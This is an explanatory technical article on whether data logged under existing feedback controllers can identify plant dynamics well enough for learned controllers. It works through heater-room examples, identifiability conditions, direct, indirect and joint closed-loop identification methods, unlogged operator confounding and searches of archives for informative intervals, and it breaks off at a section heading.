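# Can data recorded under existing controllers and operators support safe control by learned models?

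## What do operating records contain, and what would a learned controller need from them?

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to bring the two together. Room thermostats work this way, as do the control systems of refineries, waterworks and cooling plants. Most large installations also store their measurements, often for years, and engineers would like to use these archives, for example to train a learned controller, which is software that works out from data, and not from hand-written rules alone, how to run the plant with less energy or more output. The difficulty is that an incumbent controller, which may be an automatic loop, a set of rules or a human operator, was already running the plant when the data were recorded, and the way it ran the plant shapes everything in the archive.

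Hardly anyone collected these data to learn how the plant works. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), course notes on estimating a system's dynamics from data, identifies normal operation as probably the most common source of data recorded under feedback. Production plants, heating networks and water systems log data around the clock to monitor safety and performance, and switching the controller off to get cleaner data would cost too much.

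### A room at 21 degrees

Suppose a room has an electric heater and a thermostat with a setpoint, or target temperature, of 21 °C. When it is 11 °C outside, the heater runs at 30 per cent of its power. When the outdoor temperature falls to 1 °C, the thermostat raises the heater to 60 per cent, and the room stays at 21 °C. Someone using these records to estimate the heater's effect on the room would find that doubling its power appeared to have no effect.

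The better the existing controller works, the less the temperature it controls varies, and the less there is to learn from the records. A worse thermostat, which let the room cool to 20 °C before reacting, would have produced more useful data, because the drop and the recovery would both have given some information about how strongly the heater warms the room.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured this in a simulated loop. The controller keeps adjusting its output in proportion to the remaining error, against a disturbance that varies at random. The output acts directly on the controlled variable, yet the correlation between them was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link, was −0.999. The example is idealised, with exact measurements and a fast controller, but Kennaway reports that a delay in the loop hardly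 changes the correlations as long as the loop stays stable.

In the records of a well-run heating loop, the room temperature barely changes. The heater output changes a good deal, but only to offset changes in the weather. A new controller needs to know the control response, which is how the outcome changes when only the control input changes. Estimating it requires excitation, meaning variation in the input that the measured state does not determine. An operator could supply this by tossing a coin to decide whether to turn the heater up for an hour.

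Normal operation provides a little excitation by accident. For example, a schedule that lowers the setpoint every night at ten changes the heater's output for a reason unrelated to the room's temperature at that moment. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people leave at the same hour and the sun is down, so a model fitted to the records can attribute the occupants' effect on temperature to the heater.

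### What the log holds and what it leaves out

One public dataset gives a fair idea of what operating records contain. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) presents records from 11 North American buildings, collected over six years, though no single building's records cover the whole period. One of the buildings, a two-storey building in California, has 173 devices and four years of data. At each time step, the log contains device measurements, such as a zone's air temperature or the flow through a gas meter, along with the device setpoints in force and the data needed to calculate energy cost, carbon emissions and comfort. The logged actions come from the building's existing control policy.

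Those actions are mostly setpoints, such as the temperature of the water leaving the boiler, and a local loop inside the device opens and closes the valves to reach them. A learned controller for such a building would usually choose the setpoints and leave the local loops in place, so the response it has to learn includes the behaviour of those loops.

Industrial archives often include a flag showing whether each loop was in automatic or manual mode. But Shardt and Brooks, in *Automated System Identification in Mineral Processing Industries*, list missing values and unknown operating conditions among the common faults of these archives.

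Manual overrides are the most promising entries in the records, but also the most likely to mislead. They break the link between measurement and input, which excitation requires, but the log seldom records why people made them. *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?*, an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*, describes a facilities manager who changes the allowed temperature range after an occupant complains of the heat, then forgets to change it back. The archive would contain the new range and the weeks of wasted cooling, but not the complaint.

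Suppose an operator hears a pump rattle and throttles the flow, but the pump still fails an hour later. If this happens repeatedly over several years, the archive will show low flow followed by pump failures. A learner that has only the archive may conclude that throttling causes the failures, even though the noise came before both. Statisticians call the noise an unmeasured confounder, a factor outside the data that affects both the action and the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of a driver who brakes because of road conditions that no sensor recorded and that also raise the risk of an accident. The same problem can arise when the existing controller is automated. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes it arising when the system that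 generated the data had information that its replacement lacks.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), this problem disappears if each action depends only on information that is in the dataset at that time and, possibly, on randomness independent of the process, such as a coin toss. A simple thermostat with a complete log meets this condition because it acts only on the logged temperature, but it adds no random variation. Automatic loops thus tend to leave records with few hidden reasons and little excitation, while human operators tend to vary the inputs more without recording why.

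### States, inputs and limits

Control engineers describe all this with a small vocabulary, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out in a form that suits learned controllers. Time runs in steps numbered k, and the system evolves as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

Here x is the state, the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine what happens next. For the room, it includes the air temperature and the heat stored in the walls, which no sensor measures. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as heater power. The disturbance w is everything else that acts on the system, including weather, sunshine and people. The function f is the dynamics, and a learned dynamics model is an approximation to f fitted to data. A policy, or control law, is a rule that turns the current state or measurement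 into an input, as the thermostat does.

Constraints are limits on states and inputs, written g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0. For example, the room must stay above 17 °C, and the heater cannot exceed full power. Some limits are soft, meaning they can be violated briefly at the expense of some comfort or money. Others protect equipment or people and must not be violated even briefly.

Here, a controller is safe if the system it controls stays within stated limits over a stated period with at least a stated probability. Where engineers can bound the disturbances, they may require the limits to hold even in the worst case. Checking the limits at one moment is not enough because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a system can be within its limits but already past the point at which any input could keep it there. For example, a tank filled to a centimetre below the brim can still overflow if its inflow valve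 is slow to close.

The period matters as much as the probability. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so if each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within limits, the expected number of violations is about 35 a year. The phrase "with that controller in charge" matters most, because ten years without an incident under the incumbent are evidence about how the incumbent runs the plant. They are evidence about a new controller only to the extent that it would act similarly in similar states, or that the records show what would happen when it acts differently.

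### Forecasting, intervening and planning

People use dynamics models for two kinds of prediction. An energy manager may want to forecast tomorrow's temperatures and power demand with the building running as usual under the same controller. A control engineer wants to know what the temperature would be if the heater ran at 80 per cent when the thermostat would have chosen 60. *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the first task observational and the second interventional.

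In the notation of causal inference, a forecast estimates p(y | x, u), the distribution of outcomes y in records where the state was x and the input was u. Control requires p(y | x, do(u)), the distribution that would follow if someone set the input to u regardless of the incumbent's reasons for choosing it. The two agree when the records include every reason behind the incumbent's choices. Even then, the records can be used to estimate outcomes only for inputs that the incumbent sometimes used in that state. If the thermostat never ran the heater at 80 per cent in a room at 21 °C, the records contain no cases to average.

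Planning is even more demanding. A planner compares many possible input sequences spanning hours and picks the one with the best predicted result. Small errors in the predicted response can add up over the sequence, and the planned inputs may take the system into states where the model has had little data. When the planner chooses among thousands of candidates, it is also disproportionately likely to pick one whose outcome the model predicted too favourably. Liao and colleagues note that optimisation can amplify estimation error in this way when it favours actions with little support in the data.

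The usual test of a learned model covers only forecasting. An analyst fits the model to most of the records and measures its error on the rest. Both parts come from the same plant under the same controller, so that controller set every input in the test in its usual way. For the room at 21 °C, a model that ignores the heater and always predicts 21 °C would do very well on this test but would be useless for deciding how much to heat.

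Real models fail less crudely, but their errors can still grow substantially under a new controller. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, trained neural networks on data from 64 simulated houses in ordinary setpoint-following operation and tested them on 32 others. When the test houses also operated this way, the average error one hour ahead was between 0.03 and 0.08 °C, depending on the type of network. When a planning controller that used the same networks ran the heating, the error rose to between 1.1 and 3.6 °C. These results come from simulations, and they don't separate the effect of the planner's different inputs from the effect of the different states it drove the houses into.

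### Two shortages

Those two changes correspond to two separate gaps in operating records. One is a lack of excitation within familiar states. The archive may hold a hundred thousand readings of the room at 21 °C, all with the heater at exactly the power needed for the weather. More months of such data would add little information about the heater's effect.

The other is a lack of data from whole regions of operation. The recorded operating range is the set of combinations of state and input that appear in the records, and it may be far smaller than the range the equipment can reach. *BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) mapped this range for one simulated building by counting which pairings of indoor temperature and heating level occurred at 15-minute intervals over a year. Under two standard controllers, the pairings filled only a narrow band because only weather and occupancy disturbed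 the building. A learning controller that experimented during operation produced a much wider range of pairings. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a new controller would visit, so the same archive can have good coverage for a controller that stays close to past operation and poor coverage for one that departs further from it.

Either shortage can occur without the other. If an engineer adds small random changes to the heater's power while the room stays near 21 °C, the records will show very well how the room responds near that temperature but contain nothing about a room at 12 °C. If the heating once failed over a winter weekend, the records do include a room at 12 °C, but they show its long recovery only with the heater at full power, so a model cannot learn from them what half power would have done.

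Koch and colleagues also tested how much wider data help. They set their building to a range of starting indoor temperatures, applied heating levels from off to full, and checked whether a model predicted the direction of temperature change over the next 15 minutes. A model trained on a year of normal control was right in 76 per cent of cases. The same kind of model was right in 96 per cent when trained on a year in which the heating was deliberately ramped up and down. The main test covered one building at midnight on one winter date, and it mixes the two shortages, so it does not show how much each contributed. Still, predicting the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases is a serious fault in a model meant to choose heater settings.

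A modest disturbance near the usual operating point may fix a lack of excitation, but filling in missing regions requires operating the plant there or using other knowledge, for example from physics or a similar plant. Dangerous regions are the hardest to fill because the existing controller or operator was supposed to keep the plant out of them. When the plant does get close to a limit, an alarm or automatic trip usually takes over, and from then on the log mostly shows how the protection system behaves.

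### Planners and policies

Learned controllers fall into two families, which use the records differently. The first family plans with a model, and its standard form is model predictive control (MPC), which Raisch and colleagues used in their simulated houses. At each step, the controller uses the current measurements and the weather forecast to search for the sequence of heating levels over the next 12 hours that scores best. The score penalises temperatures outside the comfort band, heating effort and abrupt changes. The controller applies only the first heating level in the sequence, waits for the next measurement and repeats the search. Frequent correction limits the effect of many small errors, but it cannot compensate for a model that has the control response wrong, because each new search relies on the same mistaken response.

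The second family learns a policy, a direct mapping from measurements to control inputs, and need not predict the plant's behaviour. The simplest version learns to imitate the thermostat or the operator. Operating records suit this purpose well, but there is no reason to expect a faithful copy to outperform the original. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward, such as one for lowering energy cost while keeping the rooms comfortable. It normally learns by trying different actions. Offline reinforcement learning must work from a fixed dataset, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that this inability to explore severely limits how far a policy can improve on the one that produced the data.

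A policy without an explicit model still depends on the control response. To choose 40 per cent heating over the thermostat's 60, the learning algorithm needs some estimate of what 40 per cent leads to, even if that estimate is only a single number for expected long-run reward. The two families also overlap. Some reinforcement learning methods fit a dynamics model and practise on it, and designers can place a safety filter behind either kind of controller. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violated limit. The filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe use the dynamics to predict where an action would take the system, so building such a filter from operating records also requires the control response.

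## When can the dynamics be recovered from data recorded under feedback?

In control engineering, closed-loop identification means estimating a system's dynamics from data recorded while feedback was acting on it. Some of these records determine the dynamics completely without any experiment, while others could continue for ten more years without showing whether the input raises or lowers the output. Even a plant with one state and one input can produce both kinds of record.

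### One plant and many models that fit

Let x be a room's temperature relative to its usual target and u the heater's power relative to its usual level. The true plant is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 0.5uₖ + wₖ,

where w is a random disturbance that averages zero and is independent from one step to the next. If nobody touches the heater, a deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step. One extra unit of power raises the next temperature by half a degree. The incumbent controller applies u = −0.8x, so it cuts the power when the room is too warm. With that rule in force,

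xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ − 0.4xₖ + wₖ = 0.5xₖ + wₖ.

Suppose an analyst has only the log and fits the model xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ. Because uₖ = −0.8xₖ in every row, the model predicts (a − 0.8b)xₖ, and every pair (a, b) with a − 0.8b = 0.5 fits equally well. The true pair (0.9, 0.5) satisfies this equation, but so do (0.5, 0), where the heater has no effect, and (0.3, −0.25), where heating cools the room. These models make the same prediction for every row of the log, so neither more such rows nor a test on held-out rows can distinguish them.

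When many pairs fit equally well, common least-squares routines return the one with the smallest a² + b². Here that pair is about (0.305, −0.244), which has the wrong sign.

A controller designed to bring the false model (0.3, −0.25) to zero in one step must satisfy 0.3x − 0.25u = 0, which gives u = +1.2x. The real room then follows

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 0.6xₖ + wₖ = 1.5xₖ + wₖ.

A room that is one degree too warm gets more heat, and after ten steps it is nearly 58 degrees too warm, unless the heater reaches its limit first.

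Adding data recorded under a second gain makes it possible to recover both a and b. If the log also covers a period with u = −0.4x, the temperature in that period follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.7xₖ + wₖ, which gives a second condition, a − 0.4b = 0.7. Subtracting the first condition from this one leaves 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the true values. The change of gain is enough without an added test signal, provided there is a record of when it happened.

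The two gains have to differ enough to give a precise estimate of b. The estimate is the difference between the two fitted coefficients (0.7 and 0.5) divided by the difference between the gains. With 5,000 to 7,500 readings from each period, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.01, and b has a standard error of about 0.035. If the gain had moved only from 0.8 to 0.78, the same amount of data would leave b with a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than b itself.

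The calculation also assumes that the plant stayed the same. Suppose the room began to lose heat faster between the two periods, so that a fell from 0.9 to 0.85. The analyst would then calculate b = 0.375 and a = 0.8, and would underestimate the heater's effect by a quarter. Controllers are often retuned because the plant has changed, so this is a real risk with archived data.

### Identifiable structures and informative data

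The literature has not always had a separate word for the reason the heater log fails. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness of the minimum in Prediction Error Identification*, Bazanella, Gevers and Bombois trace how the meaning of "identifiable" shifted. Until the late 1970s, researchers mostly used it for an estimation problem with a single solution. But whether there is a single solution depends on both the form of the model, which the analyst chooses, and the data, which the analyst often cannot choose. By the late 1980s, most of the field used separate names for these two conditions.

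A model structure is identifiable if two different sets of parameter values never produce the same predictor. Bazanella and colleagues give a small example of a structure that is not identifiable, in which two lags with coefficients a and b act in series and the overall gain depends only on the product ab. Swapping a and b does not change the predicted response to any input, so no experiment can show which lag is which, and the ambiguity hardly matters for control.

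Data are informative for a chosen set of models if no two different predictors in the set make the same predictions on those data. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković stress in *Informative data* that the same records may therefore be informative for a simple model and not for a more flexible one. In the heater example, the model structure is sound, because (0.9, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.25) would give different predictions if x and u moved separately. The data are uninformative because x and u always moved together. A better algorithm for fitting the model cannot help, since both pairs make the same predictions on these data.

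A parameter is identifiable, in the older sense of the term, if only one value can explain unlimited data of the kind recorded. This sense is still useful for discussing a single parameter. Neither a nor b is identifiable from the heater log, but the combination a − 0.8b is, and for some purposes an engineer may need only such a combination.

Outside knowledge can substitute for missing data. If the engineer knows from the building's insulation that a = 0.9, they can use the log to calculate b = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.5. Even knowing only that heaters raise the temperature, so b must be positive, would rule out half of the line.

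Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, studied a more realistic case of this kind. Deposits build up on the surfaces of a heat exchanger and reduce the heat transfer coefficient, but the temperature controller compensates, which hides the loss. The setpoint is constant and the controller's gain is unknown. They show that the complete dynamics cannot be recovered under these conditions, but that the heat transfer coefficient can, provided that the flow rates, volumes and heat capacities are known and sensors measure the temperatures on both sides. The coefficient is then the only unknown in the cold stream's energy balance. In simulation, a neural network that learned only this coefficient, with the energy balance built in, tracked it well. The proof covers a simple proportional controller,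 and they leave open whether the result holds for other types.

### How much variation must come from outside

It takes surprisingly little to make the heater log informative. Suppose the incumbent controller uses the same gain but reacts one step late, so that uₖ = −0.8xₖ₋₁. The temperature now follows

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ − 0.4xₖ₋₁ + wₖ.

The model's prediction is axₖ − 0.8bxₖ₋₁. Because the current temperature xₖ and the previous temperature xₖ₋₁ vary separately, the data determine both coefficients. The coefficient of xₖ is a, and dividing the coefficient of xₖ₋₁ by −0.8 gives b. The setpoint never moved, and all the variation came from random disturbances.

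Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, turned this effect into an exact rule for linear plants with one input and one output. Let the model use the last nₐ outputs and the last n_b inputs. Let the controller look n_x steps back at its errors and n_y steps back at its own outputs. If the setpoint is constant at zero, the data determine all the parameters exactly when

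n_x ≥ nₐ or n_y ≥ n_b.

If neither holds, the setpoint must be "sufficiently rich" of order at least min(nₐ − n_x, n_b − n_y), where the order counts the frequencies present in the signal. A non-zero constant has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2, because a sine counts once at its positive and once at its negative frequency. Each step of memory that the controller lacks therefore raises the required order by one. Earlier work had shown that a complex enough controller needs no outside variation, and Gevers and colleagues showed exactly how much is needed when the controller is too simple.

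For the heater model, nₐ = n_b = 1. The plain gain has n_x = n_y = 0, which is one too low to meet the condition. The late gain has n_x = 1 and meets it. A proportional–integral (PI) controller, which responds to the current error and the sum of past errors, has n_x = n_y = 1 and also meets it.

By this rule, a constant nonzero setpoint would make b recoverable even under the plain gain. If u = 0.8(r − x) for a setpoint r, the room follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.4r + wₖ, and b can be calculated from the average level of x. In practice this is fragile, because it requires the disturbance to average exactly zero. A steady draught of unknown strength would also shift the average, and only a change in the setpoint would separate its effect from the setpoint's.

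Gevers and colleagues checked the rule in simulations with 100,000 samples each. One controller made all four parameters of a test plant recoverable with the setpoint at zero. A simpler controller left them undetermined until the setpoint was changed to a constant 1, as the rule requires. With the same plant, simpler controller and constant setpoint, they then fitted a model with two unnecessary parameters. The data no longer determined the parameters, and recovering them required a sine wave in the setpoint. Even a simple plant can therefore require more variation if the analyst fits a more complex model. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it gives little reason to hope that a far more flexible model would need less variation.

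#### Delays and sampling

A delay in the plant works much like a delay in the controller. If heat takes several steps to reach the sensor, the input that affects the current reading was a response to a much older one, so the input and the current reading no longer move in lockstep. Shardt and Huang's *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* derives how much the setpoint must vary under common industrial controllers. For a first-order plant under PI control, the required order of setpoint variation is 2 + n_D − n_k, where n_D is the number of past steps in the disturbance model and n_k is the delay in sampling intervals. Under PID control, which also responds to the error's rate of change, the required order is one lower. If the formula gives zero or less, routine data are sufficient.

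With n_D = 1, a PI loop therefore needs a delay of at least three sampling intervals. A 30-second delay meets this requirement if the log has a reading every 10 seconds, but not if it has one every minute. Archiving only one-minute averages may remove the detail that made the data informative.

Passing such a test means that unlimited data would give the right answer, but an estimate from a finite log can still be inaccurate. Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank with a 30-second delay and a time constant of 200 seconds, the time it takes to complete about 63 per cent of its response. They ran it for 5,000 seconds, 100 times at each of several sampling intervals. With one step in the setpoint halfway through, the estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. Without the step it was about 90 seconds, even after they had discarded estimates above 400 seconds,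 which occurred only in the runs without a step. In theory the data could be informative with or without the step, but the step made the estimates much more useful for designing a controller.

#### Switching, limits and several inputs

The original conditions for recovering dynamics from closed-loop data date from work by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström in the 1970s, and textbooks still use cases from that period, including switching between controllers. Switching works because two different models can make the same predictions on all the records only if they differ in how they use both past outputs and past inputs, and the controller links inputs to outputs so that the two differences cancel. One fixed controller can cause this cancellation, but two controllers that respond differently cannot both cause it for the same pair of models. In a single loop this holds for linear models of any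 order, so a log with two clearly different tunings can be more informative than a much longer log with one.

Limits on the input can help in a similar way. While the heater is stuck at full power on a cold morning, u stays constant and x keeps changing, so the data from those hours determine a directly. Combining a with the relation a − 0.8b = 0.5 from ordinary days then gives b. This again assumes that the plant is the same on cold mornings.

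*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, showed that the dynamics of a plant with many loops can be recovered without variation in every setpoint, which would be expensive and which a well-known result from the 1970s seemed to require. If the controller is complex enough relative to the model, the records need no outside variation. Where more accuracy is wanted, moving a single setpoint may provide it, since in a plant whose loops interact, a change in one setpoint makes the other controllers react too.

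### When the input follows the disturbance

Uninformative data are consistent with many models of the dynamics. Feedback can also cause a different problem, in which the analyst arrives at a single model that is wrong.

In the room held at 21 °C, the heater seemed to have no effect because its power rose whenever the weather turned colder. Feedback makes the current input depend on past disturbances. If disturbances persist, the input is also correlated with the current disturbance, and methods that rely on the two being uncorrelated give biased estimates.

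The size of the bias follows from a short formula. Suppose that for slow variations the plant multiplies its input by G and the controller multiplies its measurement by F. Let R be the power of the variation that setpoint changes add to the input, and V the power of the disturbance. The usual estimate of G, which divides the covariance of output and input by the variance of the input, tends to

(GR − FV) / (R + F²V).

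With plant G = 2, controller F = 1 and setpoint changes nine times as powerful as the disturbance, the estimate of G is 1.7. With equal power, it is 0.5. If the setpoint never moves, the estimate is −1/F = −1, the negative inverse of the controller, whatever the plant is.

In the Linköping University lecture course *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, Enqvist lists several standard techniques that handle feedback poorly, including spectral analysis, correlation analysis and the usual subspace methods, which many engineers favour for plants with many inputs and outputs. He sorts the techniques that can handle feedback into direct, indirect and joint input-output methods.

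#### The direct method

The direct method fits a model to the logged inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback, choosing the parameters that minimize the one-step-ahead prediction errors. It works if the data are informative and the model can describe both the plant and the way disturbances persist. The prediction error is then only the new, unpredictable part of the disturbance. The controller cannot have reacted to that part yet, so the correlation that feedback creates between inputs and disturbances does not bias the estimates. The method requires no knowledge of the controller, which can be arbitrarily complex.

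Its weak point is the description of the disturbance, or noise model. Enqvist shows this with 10,000 simulated samples from a first-order plant under PI control with a moving setpoint. A model that had the right order for the plant but treated the disturbance as plain measurement noise gave a clearly biased response. Adding a noise model of the right order made the estimate accurate. By his formula, the bias is small if the noise model is nearly right, if little of the input's variation comes from feedback, or if the input is strong compared with the disturbance. Routine records with a constant setpoint usually don't meet the last two conditions, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the noise model.

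If the analyst treats the disturbance in the heater log as measurement noise that doesn't affect the room's real temperature, the fit has a single solution, a = 0 and b = −0.625, instead of a whole line of them. This solution again has the heater cooling the room, yet it predicts the log exactly as well as the true model does. Gevers and colleagues prove that models of this type have a unique solution under any nonzero linear controller. That uniqueness depends on the noise assumption, so if the assumption is false, the unique solution can be wrong, as it is here.

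One remedy is a model flexible enough to describe almost any disturbance. On the same simulated data, Enqvist fitted a model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs, then reduced it to first order. The reduced model was accurate, but his setpoint varied a good deal. By the rule of Gevers and colleagues, a model of that size under PI control needs setpoint variation of order 49, or roughly 25 sine waves, to guarantee that the data determine it. The flexibility that protects against bias therefore requires more setpoint variation than an archive contains if its setpoint barely moved.

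#### The indirect and joint methods

The indirect method first estimates how the output responds to setpoint changes, which people or schedules usually make for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. It then uses the known control law to calculate the plant's dynamics. In the heater example with a moving setpoint, the analyst fits xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.4rₖ. Dividing 0.4 by the controller's gain of 0.8 gives b = 0.5, and adding 0.8b to the xₖ coefficient of 0.5 gives a = 0.9.

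The indirect method depends on knowing the controller accurately. If the documentation lists the gain as 1.0 when the installed controller used 0.8, the estimate of b will be 0.4. *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2007) warns that any departure from the assumed control law biases the indirect method. Such departures are common in real controllers. The paper gives the example of saturation, where a valve or heater reaches its limit.

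The joint input-output method avoids this by estimating how the output and the input each respond to the setpoint, then dividing the output's response by the input's. In the heater example, a lasting one-degree rise in the setpoint raises the temperature by 0.8 degrees and the power by 0.16 units on average. The ratio is 5, which equals the plant's long-run response to one unit of power, b/(1 − a), and calculating it does not require knowing the controller's gain. A variant, the two-stage method, first works out which part of the input came from the setpoint and then uses only that part to estimate the plant.

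Neither alternative to the direct method can make up for uninformative data. Pelckmans (2010) notes in his lecture slides that the indirect method has the same identifiability conditions as the direct one. Both alternatives, as described here, also need a setpoint that changed and was logged. For a loop that held 21 °C for three years, only the direct method can be tried, and it depends most on the noise model.

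Good control makes all three methods less accurate. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, compared them for periodic test signals and low noise, estimating the plant's response separately at each frequency. The variance of the estimates grows as the inverse square of the sensitivity, which is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after the controller acts. If the controller cuts slow disturbances to a tenth of their size, the estimate of the plant's response at low frequencies has about 100 times the variance it would have without feedback, for the same test signal added at the plant's input.

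### Operators who know more than the log

The discussion so far assumes that the controller acts on logged measurements, perhaps with some independent variation added. If an operator throttles a pump because it rattles, and the log doesn't record the rattle, the data can look excellent and still be biased, which makes this bias different from the kinds discussed above.

Suppose a person runs the heater. From the window she can see whether a crowd is about to come in, which will warm the room by an amount z that no sensor records. The room follows

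xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 0.5uₖ + zₖ + wₖ,

and she sets uₖ = −0.8xₖ − zₖ, turning the heat down ahead of the crowd. The input now varies independently of the measured temperature, which is what the earlier log lacked, and a regression has a single solution. But z can be worked out from the log as −uₖ − 0.8xₖ, and substituting this into the plant equation gives

xₖ₊₁ = 0.1xₖ − 0.5uₖ + wₖ.

The regression gives a = 0.1 and b = −0.5. In the data, low heat precedes a rise in temperature, because the operator lowered the heat when she saw the rise coming. More data only make the analyst more certain of the wrong sign. If the operator were more skilled and cancelled the crowd's effect completely, with uₖ = −0.8xₖ − 2zₖ, the heater would appear to have no effect.

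Some random variation in her choices would help, but a lot of it may be needed. In the first case, random variation with the same variance as her reactions to the crowd would raise the estimate of b from −0.5 to zero. Raising it to 0.45 would take 19 times that variance.

This has a formal counterpart in system identification, where the direct method assumes that the disturbances on the input and output are unrelated. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that when these disturbances are correlated, the method loses consistency, meaning that its estimates no longer approach the true values as data accumulate. Sensor noise can have the same effect. The paper's "joint-direct" method, which predicts the signals together and accounts for external excitation, handles both problems.

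A setpoint schedule drawn up in advance would also make it possible to recover b in the heater example. If the operator follows the schedule and still reacts to crowds, so that uₖ = 0.8(rₖ − xₖ) − zₖ, the crowds do not bias the fitted response to r, and dividing the fitted 0.4 by 0.8 again gives b = 0.5. This works only if the schedule is unrelated to the crowds. If she changes the setpoint because she sees people coming, the setpoint depends on the crowds too, and the estimate of b is biased as before.

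### Searching the archive for usable intervals

In most archives, the informative stretches of data will be those where someone changed a setpoint, retuned a loop or ran it by hand. *Data selection for system identification (DS4SID) from logged process records* presents one method for finding them automatically.

The most detailed search of this kind covered a chemical plant with 195 control loops, including 58 for flow, 54 for level and 50 for temperature. The archive held 37 months of data at four readings a minute, or about 1.15 billion samples. The search program first looked for stretches in which the setpoint changed or, in manual mode, the input changed. It then checked that the output varied, that the data could support a numerically stable estimate, and that past inputs improved the prediction of the output over using past outputs alone. The search took under three hours on a desktop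 computer.

It kept about 1.45 per cent of the samples, an average of around 16 days per loop out of more than three years. These samples were spread very unevenly across the loops. Flow loops supplied many of them because their setpoints changed often, whereas most loops spent most of their time in steady operation.

The program deliberately skipped automatic operation with a constant setpoint, so the 1.45 per cent does not estimate how much of the archive was informative in theory. The program's developers knew that such data can be informative if the controller is complex enough, but in their experience it very rarely led to useful models, even simple ones. The figure also counts candidates, and nobody built and tested a model from each.

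One good check was possible because engineers at the plant had run deliberate identification experiments during those years, moving inputs by hand in a series of steps. The program found all of these experiments without any information about them, along with many other intervals, and models built from the intervals it selected closely matched those from the original experiments. This confirms that the program can find good experiments, but it is weaker evidence about the intervals that nobody had planned.

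In one temperature loop running in manual mode, the input hardly changed while an outside disturbance moved the temperature a good deal. The interval passed the program's checks on variation and numerical stability. The program rejected it only because it failed the last check, which tests whether the input helps to predict the output.

Later work extends the approach to plants in which several inputs affect each output. *Machine Learning Techniques for Model Identification from Historical Data for Control* builds on Peretzki and colleagues' 2011 data-mining method and handles disturbances by grouping stretches of data with similar features. *Data Mining Techniques Applied to Historical Data of Industrial Processes* (Santo, 2020) also looks for intervals suitable for identification in systems with several variables.

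None of the checks in the chemical plant's search protects against an operator acting for reasons the log doesn't record. Data from the operator who watches for crowds would pass every check once she changed the heat noticeably, because her input varies, the estimate is numerically stable, and the input helps predict the temperature. A program cannot distinguish a planned step test from an operator's reaction to a rattling pump using the log alone, so someone has to read the shift notes or ask the people who were there.

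## Can a better controller be justified without identifying the whole plant?

An engineer choosing a controller needs to know only those parts of the dynamics that affect the choice. Suppose the room with the heater also has a vent, and someone opened and closed it on a timetable that had nothing to do with the temperature, while the heater kept to its rule u = −0.8x. With v for the vent's opening relative to its usual position, the room follows

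xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 0.5uₖ − 0.2vₖ + wₖ = 0.5xₖ − 0.2vₖ + wₖ.

The log still does not separate the heater's effect from the room's own behaviour, but it does give their combined coefficient, 0.5, and the vent's effect, −0.2. These two numbers are enough to justify a better controller without knowing the heater's strength. If the heater kept its rule and the vent opened by one unit for every degree of excess warmth, the room would follow xₖ₊₁ = 0.3xₖ + wₖ, and the variance of its temperature would fall by about 18 per cent.

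### Using records in place of a model

Much of the theory behind such shortcuts starts from Willems' fundamental lemma. It concerns a noise-free linear plant that is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it from any state to any other. The recorded input sequence can be cut into overlapping windows of k steps, with each window written as a column of a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order k if no row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the others. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) presents the lemma for a plant with n states whose input is persistently exciting of order n + L. The plant's possible trajectories of L steps are then exactly the weighted sums of recorded windows of that length. A planner can therefore search over these sums without fitting a model.

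With L = 1, the same condition guarantees that the recorded states and inputs determine the dynamics completely. For a plant with n states and m inputs, the condition can be met with as few as nm + n + m readings, which is 43 for ten states and three inputs.

Applying the lemma to ordinary records is risky. In the heater log without disturbances, each power level is half the one before, so the input is persistently exciting only of order 1, and the lemma requires order 2. With disturbances, the power varies randomly and is persistently exciting of any order. But the lemma assumes that only the recorded input drove the plant, and here the disturbances drove it. Temperature and power still change in fixed proportion, so the dynamics are as ambiguous as before. A more reliable test stacks the states on top of the inputs and checks that the combined matrix has rank n + m. *Statistical Learning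 Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the counterpart for noisy data, where the usual least-squares formula works only if a matrix built from both states and inputs is invertible.

### Which gains the records can certify

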